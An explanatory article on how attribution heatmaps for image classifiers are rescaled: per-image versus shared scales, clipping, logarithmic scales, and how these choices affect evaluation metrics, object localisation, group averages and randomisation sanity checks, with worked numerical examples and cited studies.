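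A shared scale has to cover the differences between images as well as the long tail of values within each image. In the fireboat photograph, the pixel 25 times weaker than the peak was at level 10 on the image's own scale. If the peak reached only 2 per cent of a shared scale, that pixel would fall to level 0.2.

Large sets are also more likely to contain a map with an unusually high peak. If one image in 1,000 has such a map, a random set of 10 images has a 1 per cent chance of including at least one. The chance is 63 per cent for a set of 1,000 and 99 per cent for a set of 5,000. Under global max scaling, the heatmap for the same photograph therefore tends to look darker in a larger set.

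Not every method produces long tails. *Deep interpretable architecture for plant diseases classification* (2019) shows histograms of heatmap values after min-max rescaling. Values from Grad-CAM, plain gradients and Deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP) cluster near zero and become rarer towards 1. Values from two variants of LRP roughly form a bell curve around 0.5, probably because positive and negative values are about equally common and zero lands near the middle. Clipping has less effect on how visible the faint pixels are in such a map, but the whole map can still be much weaker than others in the set.

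### Graphical integrity and coverage

Sundararajan and colleagues describe a conflict between two principles. Graphical integrity, which they take from Edward Tufte's work on statistical graphics, requires a picture to match the proportions in the data, so a pixel with twice the attribution should look twice as bright. They accept that an exact match is hard to achieve because the eye doesn't respond linearly to brightness. Coverage, which they introduce, requires a large share of the important features to be visible. Clipping at the 99th percentile reduces the fireboat's ratio from 25 to 5, which improves coverage but makes the top 1 per cent of pixels look the same.

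"Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions" applies the principles of graphical integrity and coverage to one image at a time, but the same conflict between them arises across a set. Graphical integrity requires a shared scale, because a pixel with twice the attribution of another should look twice as bright, even if the two are in different images. Coverage requires every heatmap to show its main features, which is easiest with separate scales.

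Sundararajan and colleagues ran a study with five ophthalmologists to find out how much coverage doctors want. For each of 87 retinal photographs, two of the doctors first graded the eye for diabetic retinopathy. They then saw clipped and unclipped heatmaps of the same attributions side by side and chose the one that better supported their assessment. The clipping limits were the 30th and 95th percentiles, as in the researchers' example of a retina with severe disease.

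The doctors preferred the unclipped heatmaps by about two to one. These missed important features more often than the clipped ones but highlighted irrelevant ones less often. When doctors preferred the clipped version, it was mostly because the unclipped one had missed something. The photograph of severe disease for which two ophthalmologists preferred clipping was therefore an exception. Sundararajan and colleagues conclude that their clipping was probably too aggressive, and they suggest giving viewers a slider. For a set of images, one slider would have to control all the heatmaps, because separate sliders would bring back separate scales.

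In a second comparison, with 51 photographs, the doctors preferred outlines around the most important regions to the clipped heatmaps, again by about two to one. In 31 of the 36 cases where they preferred the heatmap, they said the outlines had missed features. Outlines don't need a colour scale, but they have the same weakness as per-image normalisation. The software ranks the regions within each image by total attribution and keeps a fixed number, so it can outline regions even in a healthy eye.

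The study measured what doctors preferred, not how accurately they graded. Its 174 judgements of clipping came from only five people, although the error bars treat the judgements as independent. None of the heatmaps used a scale shared between patients. The doctors didn't mind losing faint pixels as long as they could see the essential features, but a shared scale set by one eye with extreme values could darken those features too.

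### What clipping does to a set

A cap at the 99th percentile of a single map gives the top colour to about 1 per cent of that map's pixels. If the percentile comes from the whole set, about 1 per cent of all pixels get the top colour, but these can be concentrated in a few strong maps. In the set of 100 maps, the 10,000 largest of the million values consist of 5,450 values of 1 or more and 4,550 values of 0.5 from the strong map's background. The cap is therefore 0.5, and every pixel in the strong map gets the top colour.

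The table gives the grey levels of the strongest, middle and weakest pixels in each kind of map.

| Value at the top of the scale | Ordinary map (1, 0.2, 0.01) | Strong map (50, 10, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Each map's own maximum | 255, 51, 3 | 255, 51, 3 |
| Maximum of the set: 50 | 5, 1, 0 | 255, 51, 3 |
| 99th percentile of all pixels: 0.5 | 255, 102, 5 | 255, 255, 255 |
| 95th percentile of the 100 peaks: 1 | 255, 51, 3 | 255, 255, 128 |

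Scaling by the percentile of all pixels makes the ordinary maps legible but turns the strong map into a blank white square, which would look the same if all its values were ten times higher. The percentile of the peaks works better here because it keeps the contrast between the strong map's object and its background. A cap at the 95th percentile of the peaks also means that at most about 5 per cent of the maps contain any clipped pixels. A percentile of all pixels, such as the dataset-wide 99th percentile that Tětková and colleagues use for barley grains, doesn't limit how much of any one map is clipped.

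Empty background also lowers a percentile of all pixels. Adding a blank margin of 10,000 pixels to every map in the example lowers the 99th percentile from 0.5 to 0.2, although the evidence in the images hasn't changed. A percentile of the maps' peaks would stay the same, but each peak is the value of one pixel, so a few noisy pixels can distort that percentile in a small set. With nine peaks of 1 and one of 50, the usual linear interpolation puts the 95th percentile at about 28, which leaves the nine ordinary maps almost black.

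Clipping can bring back the false colours of per-image normalisation. Suppose a diseased eye has 500 pixels at 1, a healthy eye has 500 pixels at 0.1, and all other pixels are close to zero. If half the eyes are diseased, the 99th percentile of all pixels is 1, and the strongest pixels in healthy eyes reach only a tenth of the scale. If only 5 per cent are diseased, as might happen in screening, the percentile falls to 0.1, and the strongest pixels in every healthy eye get the same top colour as those in a diseased eye. A percentile of the peaks fails in the same way when diseased eyes are rare enough.

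Published choices of percentile vary widely. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) clips at the 80th and 99th percentiles, which gives the bottom colour to 80 per cent of the pixels and the top colour to 1 per cent. In the eye study, those shares were 30 and 5 per cent. The choice has a larger effect when one pair of percentile bounds applies to a whole set, because a map with only moderate attributions can fall entirely below the lower bound and be shown in the bottom colour throughout.

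One scale can also hide differences between strong maps, and those differences can be the main result. *Deep Semantic Iterative Reconstruction* (Zhu, 2026) describes a detector of abnormal medical images whose maps show how badly a network reconstructs each part of an image, rather than attributing a classifier's output. The largest value in each map is the image's anomaly score. If the display clips everything above 2, images with scores of 3 and 9 look equally abnormal at their worst point.

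### Colours that depend on the other images

Removing the strong map from the example lowers the maximum of the set from 50 to 1. The strongest pixels in the other 99 heatmaps rise from level 5 to level 255, although neither the network nor those images have changed. Two hospitals that each use global normalisation could therefore show the heatmap for the same X-ray in different colours, and so could one hospital in two different weeks. Meteorologists face the same problem with daily cloud pictures. *Color Coding of Large Value Ranges Applied to Meteorological Data* (2022) rejects colour schemes that adapt to each day's data because pictures from different days could not be compared.

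For video, the set can be the frames of one clip. *Expresso-AI* (2026), which explains networks that diagnose depression from video, uses one scale for all the frames in a clip and leaves 2 per cent of attributions outside its range as outliers. A viewer can then compare moments within a clip, but not clips of two patients. Cutting the most expressive second from a clip could also brighten all the remaining frames. The researchers report that this scaling gave very smooth maps, unlike the speckled ones common for single images. Dividing every frame by the same number can't smooth a pattern, though it can make faint speckles too dark to see. The smoothness may also come from the video network.

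A shared scale can also mislead when classes have different typical peaks. Suppose "zebra" maps usually peak at 5 and "lawnmower" maps at 1. A lawnmower map with an unusually high peak of 2 still looks weaker than a zebra map with an unusually low peak of 3. The colours are correct for comparing how much each pixel adds to its logit, but they mislead a viewer who wants to know whether the lawnmower map is strong for its class.

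In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019) trained a network to distinguish brain scans of Alzheimer's patients from those of healthy people and computed average LRP maps for both groups. All the maps explain the Alzheimer's score, even those of healthy people, so they can share a scale. If each map had instead explained the predicted class, the top colour would have marked signs of disease in one group and signs of health in the other. Healthy people typically had Alzheimer's scores between 0 and 0.5, so their maps also contained some evidence for the disease. A shared scale can show how much less evidence they contained than the patients' maps.

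Mixing explanation methods on one scale is harder to justify. *Does Explainability Transfer?* notes that the outputs of different methods have "vastly different numerical scales", so the method with the largest numbers would set the scale and the other methods' heatmaps would look empty. Mixing networks causes a similar problem if one network's logits are generally larger than another's. The network with smaller logits would appear to use less of the image, even if it classified the images equally well.

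### Scales fixed in advance

Fixed reference bounds avoid this dependence on the other images. *Feature Accentuation* takes its bounds from the attributions of a large collection of natural images. If $P_{q_1}$ and $P_{q_2}$ are the lower and upper percentiles of all the values in the collection, the rescaled value is

$$S_i(p) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A_i(p) \le P_{q_1} \\[4pt] \dfrac{A_i(p) - P_{q_1}}{P_{q_2} - P_{q_1}} & \text{if } P_{q_1} < A_i(p) < P_{q_2} \\[8pt] 1 & \text{if } A_i(p) \ge P_{q_2} \end{cases}$$

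The method uses attributions to decide which parts of a picture to show, so their values must be comparable across images. It alters a photograph to exaggerate whatever raises a chosen output of the network, then uses the rescaled attributions as an opacity mask. In one example, the researchers exaggerated "school bus" in a photograph of an iguana. The altered photograph contained bus-like features, although the network hadn't associated any part of the original with a bus. If each image had its own scale, the mask would still reveal some of these features, because the strongest attribution in any map becomes 1. With bounds from many images, the mask can hide the whole picture, or reveal all of it if the photograph is full of the feature, such as one covered in bananas.

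The user sets both percentiles. The lower one determines how strong an attribution must be for a region to start to appear, and the upper one determines how strong it must be for the region to be fully visible. The case for this scaling is based on reasoning and example pictures. The paper's experiment with 298 participants compared kinds of explanation, not ways of normalising them.

Researchers who model human visual attention proposed a similar scale much earlier. Their saliency maps predict where people will look in a picture rather than explain a classifier. *Cue Normalization Schemes in Saliency-based Visual Attention Models* (Ouerhani, Jost and colleagues, 2006) uses a model that computes separate maps for intensity, colour and orientation, then adds them up with weights. The standard procedure first rescaled each map using its own minimum and maximum. In an almost colourless scene,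 this stretches the faint colour map to the same range as the other two, so it can have a comparable influence on the sum.

Their "long-term" normalisation instead divides each map by a typical peak for that cue, averaged over more than 500 training images. If $C_q$ is the cue's map for training image $q$, and $n$ is the number of training images, the divisor is

$$\bar{M} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{q=1}^{n} \max_p C_q(p)$$

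In their example pictures, with one scale for both, an image in which nothing stood out got a nearly flat saliency map, while an image with two bright yellow fish got high values. Separate scales had given the two images similar values.

Ouerhani and colleagues tested the two procedures against eye movements on about 40 images that weren't in the training set. Twenty people viewed most of the images for five seconds each, and a group of seven viewed the other five images. The score was the average saliency at the points where people looked minus the average at random points. Long-term normalisation scored over 22 per cent higher on average, and it also scored higher when only the first one, three or five fixations were counted.

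This supports learned constants for combining cues, but it is weaker evidence for comparing heatmaps. Long-term normalisation changes the balance between intensity, colour and orientation within each image, and the better predictions may come from that. Doubling every saliency value also doubles the score, and the paper doesn't describe giving the final maps equal ranges before scoring, so part of the 22 per cent could come from larger saliency values.

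The average of the peaks is less sensitive to an outlier than their maximum. In the example with 99 peaks of 1 and one of 50, the average is 1.49, so the ordinary maps reach level 171 instead of level 5. But the average isn't an upper bound, so the strong map's peak becomes about 34 and the software has to clip it before drawing the picture.

Fixed bounds can also become outdated. If someone retrains the network or a hospital buys a new camera, typical attributions may double, and many more pixels will exceed the upper bound. The display would look as if the network had found more evidence in every patient. Recording the share of pixels outside the bounds would help detect this. Someone still has to decide when to compute new bounds, though, and heatmaps from before and after the change won't be comparable.

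### Logarithmic and power scales

A non-linear colour scale can make weak maps visible without giving all the strong values the same colour. For attributions that are never negative, a power scale raises each value to an exponent $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 after dividing by the maximum of the set:

$$S_i(p) = \left(\frac{A_i(p)}{M}\right)^{\gamma}$$

A logarithmic scale gives every tenfold increase the same step in colour, starting from a smallest visible value $m$:

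$$S_i(p) = \frac{\log\big(A_i(p)/m\big)}{\log\big(M/m\big)}$$

The table shows the grey levels for the same 100 maps on a square-root scale ($\gamma = 0.5$) and on a logarithmic scale that starts at 0.01.

| Scale from 0 or 0.01 to 50 | Ordinary map (1, 0.2, 0.01) | Strong map (50, 10, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5, 1, 0 | 255, 51, 3 |
| Square root | 36, 16, 4 | 255, 114, 26 |
| Logarithmic | 138, 90, 0 | 255, 207, 117 |

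Both non-linear scales keep the values in order, within each map and between maps. The square root reduces the fireboat's ratio from 25 to 5, as clipping at the 99th percentile did, but without making the strongest pixels equal.

On square-root and logarithmic scales, grey level is not proportional to attribution. On the square-root scale, a pixel with four times the attribution gets only twice the grey level. On the logarithmic scale, the strong map's peak has less than twice the grey level of an ordinary peak, although its attribution is 50 times higher. On the same scale, the middle pixels in an ordinary map look about two thirds as strong as the peak, when they are a fifth as strong. A viewer who adds up the brightness of a region will therefore overestimate large, faint areas.

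A logarithmic scale also depends heavily on where it starts. If it starts at 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the background of the ordinary maps rises from level 0 to level 89, and numerical noise could look like evidence. Zero and negative values have no logarithm at all. For signed maps, one solution is to take the logarithm of the size, add a constant so that zero stays at zero, and put the sign back:

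$$S_i(p) = \operatorname{sign}\big(A_i(p)\big)\, \frac{\log\big(1 + |A_i(p)|/c\big)}{\log\big(1 + M/c\big)}$$

Here $M$ is the largest absolute value in the set. The scale is almost linear for values much smaller than $c$ and almost logarithmic for values much larger, so $c$ determines how visible weak attributions are.

Research on other kinds of data suggests how well viewers can read such scales. *Lost in Magnitudes* (2024) notes that when values span a wide range, linear scales make only the larger ones legible, and that logarithmic scales help with some tasks, such as finding extremes. *Color Coding of Large Value Ranges Applied to Meteorological Data* tested logarithmic colour scales on measurements of ice in clouds, which ranged from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-2}$. The analysis covered 48 people, about half of whom had a degree in meteorology. With Viridis, a common colour map that runs from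 dark purple to yellow, 98 per cent correctly compared the values of two marked regions, but only 10 per cent could name the largest and smallest powers of ten shown.

A viewer of logarithmic heatmaps may therefore see which of two regions has the stronger attributions but not whether they are twice or 100 times as strong. The cloud researchers improved on this with a scheme that gives each power of ten its own hue and shows smaller differences by brightness. With these colours, 71 per cent of participants named both powers of ten correctly, and comparisons between regions were as accurate as with Viridis. The scheme doesn't suit data with both positive and negative values, so it would work for Grad-CAM but not for signed Integrated Gradients maps.

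## Does the choice change measured results, or only the picture?

Rescaling changes a measured result only when the measurement depends on the size of the attributions as well as their order. For example, dividing the map (0, 2, 4, 8) by its maximum gives (0, 0.25, 0.5, 1). The last pixel is the strongest in both maps, so a test that uses only the position of the strongest pixel gives the same result. But a test that counts the pixels above 0.6 gives three for the raw map and one for the rescaled map.

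### Measures that use only the order of the pixels

The pointing game takes the pixel with the highest attribution and counts a hit if it lies inside the object's bounding box. Deletion replaces an image's pixels in order from highest to lowest attribution and records how quickly the class score falls. Insertion adds the original pixels in the same order to an uninformative image, such as random noise, and records how quickly the score rises. Spearman's rank correlation compares two maps after replacing every value with its rank.

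All of these scores stay the same under any strictly increasing rescaling of a map, including min-max rescaling, max scaling and a logarithmic scale, whether the constants come from one map or many.

Clipping can change measured results because it creates ties. Capping a 224 by 224 map at the 99th percentile leaves about 500 pixels tied for the maximum, and the software running the pointing game may take the first one in memory. Ties also affect deletion and insertion. *Fidelity of Ensemble Aggregation for Saliency Map Explanations using Bayesian Optimization Techniques* (Mahlau and Nolde, 2022) tested iGOS++, which gives many pixels an attribution of exactly zero. The software had to add or remove those pixels in random order, which gave the method's insertion curve an unusual S shape.

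Taking absolute values can change how the pixels rank, because a pixel that counts strongly against the class may then rank first. Deletion would start by removing that pixel, and the class score would probably rise.

The August 2026 benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?* compares 13 attribution methods on eight image networks, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. It applies both absolute values and min-max rescaling to every map. The rescaling can't affect any score in its pointing game, but taking absolute values can, because it may move the peak of a map that has negative values. Integrated Gradients maps have negative values, while Grad-CAM maps do not.

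### Measures that use the values

Other measures use the values in different ways, so only some kinds of rescaling affect them. The table covers changes that the software makes to each map separately.

| Measure | Multiplying each map by its own constant | Subtracting each map's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, deletion, insertion, rank correlation | No effect | No effect |
| Pearson's correlation between two maps | No effect | No effect |
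| Share of attribution inside the object, sparseness, entropy | No effect | Changes the score |
| Anything with one threshold for all images | Changes the score | Changes the score |
| Structural similarity with fixed constants | Changes the score | Changes the score |

Like Pearson's correlation, normalised scanpath saliency (one of the gaze-prediction scores that Bylinskii and colleagues analyse) is unaffected by any earlier linear rescaling of the map. This is because it subtracts the map's mean and divides by its standard deviation before averaging the values at the points where people looked.

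The same is true of faithfulness correlation, one of the measures in *Does Explainability Transfer?*. The software changes 224 pixels at a time, adds up their attributions and correlates these sums with the changes in the network's output. Subtracting a map's minimum lowers every sum by the same amount, 224 times the minimum, which does not affect the correlation.

Taking absolute values does affect the score. If half of the changed pixels support the class and half count against it, the output may hardly change. The signed attributions then add up to almost zero, while their absolute values add up to a large number. The benchmark's average scores all lay between −0.072 and 0.085, too close to zero to separate the methods. Taking absolute values may partly explain this for methods with signed maps, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Grad-CAM has no negative values and its scores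 were just as close to zero.

The energy-based pointing game measures the share of a map's total attribution that falls on the object. Suppose a map has four pixels with the values (2, 2, 2, 6), and the last pixel is the object. The object's share is 6 out of 12, or 50 per cent. Min-max rescaling turns the map into (0, 0, 0, 1) and raises the share to 100 per cent. Max scaling gives (0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 1) and leaves the share at 50 per cent. Min-max rescaling therefore raises the scores of methods whose weakest attribution is far above zero, but not of those whose weakest attribution is near zero.

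A method's score can depend on whether a test uses the heatmap's peak or the whole map. On three of the benchmark's networks, Grad-CAM had a perfect pointing-game score of 1.00, but only 0.51 to 0.60 of its attribution lay on the object, which is what the energy-based pointing game measures. VarGrad, which measures how much gradients vary when noise is added to the image, matched or beat Grad-CAM on the energy-based test on five of the eight networks. Some of the difference between the two tests comes from the shape of the target. The pointing game used a bounding box, which a random point hits about 60 per cent of the time, while the energy-based version used the object's exact outline, which covers 18 per cent of the average image.

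Sparseness is even more sensitive to the minimum. The benchmark measures it with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all pixels have the same value and approaches 1 when a few pixels hold nearly all of the total value. The map (0.90, 0.92, 0.95, 1.00) has a coefficient of 0.02. Min-max rescaling changes the map to (0, 0.2, 0.5, 1) and raises the coefficient to 0.49, although the pattern is the same.

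In the benchmark, RISE, which hides random parts of the image thousands of times and records the class score, had a sparseness of only 0.022 to 0.036. A value that low is typical of a map with a high minimum. A smooth map that ran from 0 to 1 would normally have a much higher sparseness, so the software may not have subtracted the minimum before computing it.

Some measures penalise zeros heavily, and min-max rescaling always produces at least one. Bylinskii and colleagues describe a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that compares a predicted map with where people looked, with lower scores being better. If a tenth of the viewers' gaze falls on a cell with a predicted value of zero, that cell alone adds about 3.4 to the score. By comparison, a map that rates every pixel equally scores 2.09 on their benchmark. Clipping at a lower percentile can set a whole region to zero and so make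 this penalty much more likely.

Rescaling can also hide a change that a test is supposed to detect. Stability tests add a little noise to an image and measure how much the attribution map changes. If the noise halves every attribution, the raw maps differ by half the original values. After per-image normalisation, the maps are identical, and the method looks perfectly stable.

### Finding objects with a single threshold

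The clearest evidence that per-image rescaling can change a published result comes from weakly supervised object localisation. Researchers train a classifier on photographs labelled by class but not by object position. They compute a class activation map for each test photograph, keep the pixels above a threshold, draw a box around those pixels, and compare the box with the object's true position.

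*Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* compares four ways of rescaling the maps before this step. Two of them are per-image min-max rescaling and per-image max scaling. Percentile as a standard for thresholding (PaS), a scheme from an earlier study, is min-max rescaling with the 90th percentile in place of the maximum. The paper's own proposal, inferior value removal (IVR), replaces the minimum with a percentile instead. If $P_{i,q}$ is the $q$-th percentile of map $i$, and $m_i$ and $M_i$ are again its minimum and maximum, the formulas for PaS and IVR are

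$$\text{PaS: } S_i(p) = \frac{A_i(p) - m_i}{P_{i,90} - m_i} \qquad\qquad \text{IVR: } S_i(p) = \frac{A_i(p) - P_{i,q}}{M_i - P_{i,q}}$$

All four schemes rank the pixels in a map in the same order. If the researchers could choose the best threshold for each photograph, the four schemes would produce the same boxes. The results differ only because one threshold has to work for the whole dataset.

A single very low value can ruin such a threshold. Suppose two maps both have a background of 0, a weakly activated part of the object at 0.2 and a strong part at 0.4. They differ only in one small dark spot, with a value of −0.1 in the first map and −0.4 in the second. The table gives the rescaled values of the background, the weak part and the strong part.

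| Scheme | First map | Second map |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.2, 0.6, 1 | 0.5, 0.75, 1 |
| Max | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |
| PaS, if the 90th percentile is 0.2 | 0.33, 1, 1.67 | 0.67, 1, 1.33 |
| IVR, if the chosen percentile is 0 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5, 1 |

A threshold of 0.4 separates the object from the background in the first map under every scheme. In the second map, min-max rescaling and PaS lift the background above the threshold, so the box covers nearly the whole photograph. This happens because the zero point moves from image to image. In the experiments, almost every bird photograph whose map had a minimum below −0.07 failed the strictest localisation test under min-max rescaling.

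The next table shows CAM's scores, averaged over three networks. For ImageNet and CUB, the collection of bird photographs, the score is the percentage of boxes whose overlap with the true box reaches a threshold, averaged over three thresholds. For OpenImages, it is pixel-level average precision.

| Scheme | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 62.36 | 61.13 | 60.01 |
| Max | 63.50 | 62.37 | 61.37 |
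| PaS | 63.57 | 60.23 | 57.21 |
| IVR | 64.18 | 64.29 | 60.62 |

Max scaling beats min-max rescaling by a little over one point on each dataset. IVR does best on ImageNet and CUB, but the researchers could tune its percentile, which they did on separate photographs with known object positions. The best values ranged from the 25th to the 60th percentile on these two datasets. PaS does worst on CUB and OpenImages, probably because dividing by a smaller number raises the background further.

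Max scaling doesn't help every localisation method. Adversarial complementary learning (ACoL) trains two network branches, each erasing the regions the other relies on. Its scores were slightly lower with max scaling than with min-max rescaling on all three datasets, for example 55.74 against 56.26 on OpenImages.

The choice of scheme also changes which method looks best. In an earlier benchmark that used min-max rescaling for every method, the methods developed after CAM hardly improved on it. On the bird photographs, CAM's 61.13 with min-max rescaling is practically level with the best of the six methods. With IVR, CAM reaches 64.29, but Hide-and-Seek, which trains the network on photographs with random patches missing, rises from 60.58 to 67.85. The benchmark's conclusion holds for ImageNet and OpenImages but not for the birds.

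Another experiment supports the explanation that low values cause the problem. In CAM, negative values in a map come from negative weights in the network's last layer. When the researchers set those weights to zero, max scaling no longer did better than min-max rescaling. On the bird photographs, Hide-and-Seek then scored 75.31 with min-max rescaling and 74.89 with max scaling. IVR still scored highest, at 77.26, so removing weak positive values from the background also seems to help.

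All four schemes take their constants from one map at a time, so the study is evidence that a bad minimum does harm, but not evidence for or against a global scale. Kim and colleagues applied one threshold to raw values in their bird-species test of CALM, but those values came from a different method and a retrained network. For ordinary CAMs, raw values might do badly on these benchmarks. If the threshold is 0.15 and a map peaks at 0.1, there is no box, which counts as an error because every test photograph contains the object. In a collection where many photographs don't contain it, an empty result could be correct.

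### Averaging maps from many images

Researchers often average attribution maps to find which regions a network uses across a group, such as patients with the same disease. Suppose two maps of two regions each have the values (8, 0) and (0, 0.8). The average of the raw maps is (4, 0.4), so the first region looks ten times as important as the second. If the software normalises each map first, the maps become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their average is (0.5, 0.5).

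Both averages are correct answers to different questions. The raw average is the mean contribution of each region to the output across the group. The average of normalised maps is how strong each region tends to be compared with the strongest region in the same image. Dividing each map by its own maximum turns the result into a weighted average:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{A_i(p)}{M_i}$$

Each map has weight $1/M_i$, so one unit of attribution in the second map counts ten times as much as one unit in the first. If every map has the same divisor $M$, normalising before averaging gives the same result as normalising afterwards, because $M$ can move outside the sum. Dividing both example maps by 8 and averaging them gives (0.5, 0.05), which is the raw average divided by 8.

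The order of operations matters most when researchers compare two groups. Suppose every patient's map is (8, 4) and every healthy person's map is (0.8, 0.4). The raw averages differ by a factor of ten. Per-image normalisation turns every map into (1, 0.5), so the difference between the group averages becomes zero everywhere. A study that normalised first could report that the network treats the two groups alike.

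Raw averages have the opposite weakness, since a single extreme map can determine them. If 99 maps are (0, 1) and one is (200, 0), the raw average is (2, 0.99). The first region appears about twice as important as the second, although it contributed in only one image. Normalising each map before averaging gives (0.01, 0.99), which describes the typical image much better. The median of the raw maps, (0, 1), also describes it well and keeps the original units.

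A reader can't tell from the finished picture whether normalisation came before or after averaging, because the software usually rescales an average again before colouring it. Min-max rescaling turns the raw average into (1, 0), whatever its original units. Anyone who publishes a group average, like the brain maps Böhle and colleagues computed for Alzheimer's patients, therefore needs to state the order.

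### Combining several explanation methods

Researchers have to rescale maps from different methods before averaging them for the same image. Mahlau and Nolde combined seven methods whose raw values have very different ranges. RISE values lie between 0 and 1, SmoothGrad gradients are mostly close to zero, and PolyCAM, a relative of CAM, multiplies activations and can return any positive number. Without rescaling, the average looked almost exactly like the PolyCAM map.

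They compared min-max rescaling with three alternatives. The z-score subtracts a map's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The $\ell_1$ norm divides by the sum of the absolute values, and the $\ell_2$ norm divides by the square root of the sum of the squares. If $c_k$ is what a scheme subtracts from the map of method $k$ and $d_k$ is what it divides by, the average over $K$ methods is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{A^{(k)}(p) - c_k}{d_k} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{A^{(k)}(p)}{d_k} - \text{constant}$$

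Normalisation subtracts the same value from every pixel, which doesn't change their order. Insertion and deletion depend only on that order, so if either is the final test, the schemes differ only in their divisors, which act as weights for the methods.

Those weights can determine which pixel ranks highest. For example, suppose one map is (0.90, 0.92, 0.95, 1.00), which has a high minimum like a RISE map, and another is (0.1, 0, 0, 0), in which only the first pixel matters. The table shows their average at the first and last pixels.

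| Scheme | Divisors of the two maps | First pixel | Last pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Z-score | 0.038 and 0.043 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| $\ell_1$ norm | 3.77 and 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| $\ell_2$ norm | 1.89 and 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The two pixels tie under min-max rescaling. The last pixel ranks higher under the z-score, and the first ranks higher under both norms because the first map's high minimum inflates its norm and reduces the map's weight.

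Mahlau and Nolde tested each scheme on a ResNet-18 network and averaged the results over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Min-max rescaling had the best insertion score, which surprised them because it uses only two values from each map. The $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms had the best deletion scores. The z-score came close to the best on both measures, so they recommend it as the best balance.

The norms may do well on deletion because they favour sparse maps. A map with a few strong pixels has a small norm relative to its peak, so it gets a large weight. Even on their own, three of the seven methods, including iGOS++, whose maps contain many zeros, did well on deletion and much worse on insertion. The recommended z-score is a reasonable default, but the evidence for it comes from one network and from curves that lie close together. Changing how the rescaled maps were combined also had little effect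 on deletion, with scores ranging only from 0.0295 to 0.0324 across ten rules.

The subtracted part does matter for combination rules that aren't plain averages. The best rule in the study takes the average at each pixel and subtracts half the standard deviation between the methods, which lowers the values of pixels where the methods differ. With z-scores, it raised the insertion score on ImageNet from 0.3808 to 0.3896. How much two methods differ at a pixel depends on where the normalisation scheme sets zero for each, so the advantage might be different under another scheme.

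### Tests that scramble the network

A model randomisation test checks whether an attribution map depends on what a network has learned. The researcher computes a map, replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, computes the map again, and measures how similar the two maps are. The usual version randomises the last layer first and works back towards the first layer. If the map hardly changes, it can't be a good account of how the trained network reached its prediction.

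Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported that maps from random and trained networks were similar both visually and by numerical measures. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in their reply, *A Note about*, traced the result for Integrated Gradients to two choices in the analysis. The comparison ignored the signs of the attributions, and it included pixels whose attribution was zero only because they matched the baseline. After correcting both, they found no correlation between the random and trained networks' maps.

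The later and better-known paper by the same group, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reports results with and without signs. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation stayed high with absolute values, but with signs it dropped to zero almost as soon as the researchers scrambled the top layers. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also reports a rank correlation close to zero for Integrated Gradients once the last layer was random.

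The signs have a large effect because these methods multiply a gradient by the input. Suppose four pixels have the brightness values 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each gradient is either 1 or −1. The trained network might give the map (1, 2, −3, −4) and the scrambled one (1, −2, 3, −4), which have a rank correlation of 0.2. Taking absolute values turns both maps into (1, 2, 3, 4), a copy of the image, and raises the correlation to 1. A viewer who sees only the strength of the colours would also recognise the image in both maps.

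Per-image normalisation can't cause this difference, because no increasing rescaling changes rank correlation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* scales its maps to the range −1 to 1 for display. It acknowledges that this scaling hides the completeness of Integrated Gradients but argues that it won't affect how people perceive the pictures.

The scale does matter for another common measure, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two maps. If $\mu$ stands for a patch's mean, $\sigma^2$ for its variance and $\sigma_{UV}$ for the covariance between patches $U$ and $V$, the index is

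$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_U\mu_V + C_1}{\mu_U^2 + \mu_V^2 + C_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{UV} + C_2}{\sigma_U^2 + \sigma_V^2 + C_2}$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the range of values the maps could take. For a range of 1, $C_2$ is usually 0.0009. If two unrelated patches have equal means, the first fraction is 1 and the covariance is 0. When both patches have a standard deviation of 0.1, their similarity is 0.04. Dividing every value by ten reduces the standard deviation to 0.01 and raises the similarity to 0.82.

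If the software divides each map by its maximum, one extreme pixel in each can make two unrelated maps look alike, because the constants then dominate the similarity formula. An attribution method could fail the randomization test for this reason alone. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) avoid most of this problem in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* by dividing each map by its second moment, which depends on the squares of all the pixels.

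At least one result stays the same when the normalisation changes. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, performs poorly in both *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and the tests by Binder and colleagues. The two studies differ in more than their normalisation, so comparing normalisations on the same maps would give better evidence.

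The randomisation test's main weakness as a way of ranking methods is that a useless method returning random pixels would get an excellent score, and no normaliser can fix this. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with fixed means and no negative covariance, random noise gives the lowest possible similarity. Noise has zero covariance with any other map, and dividing by a constant leaves it at zero. When they blurred the regions with the highest attributions in 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how far the prediction fell, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did clearly better than plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. They conclude that a randomisation test can show whether scrambling has any effect on a map, but shouldn't be used to decide which of two methods is better.

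They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the later layers are scrambled. If the unscrambled layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the network can't respond to it either. Comparing absolute values gives this shared structure more weight.

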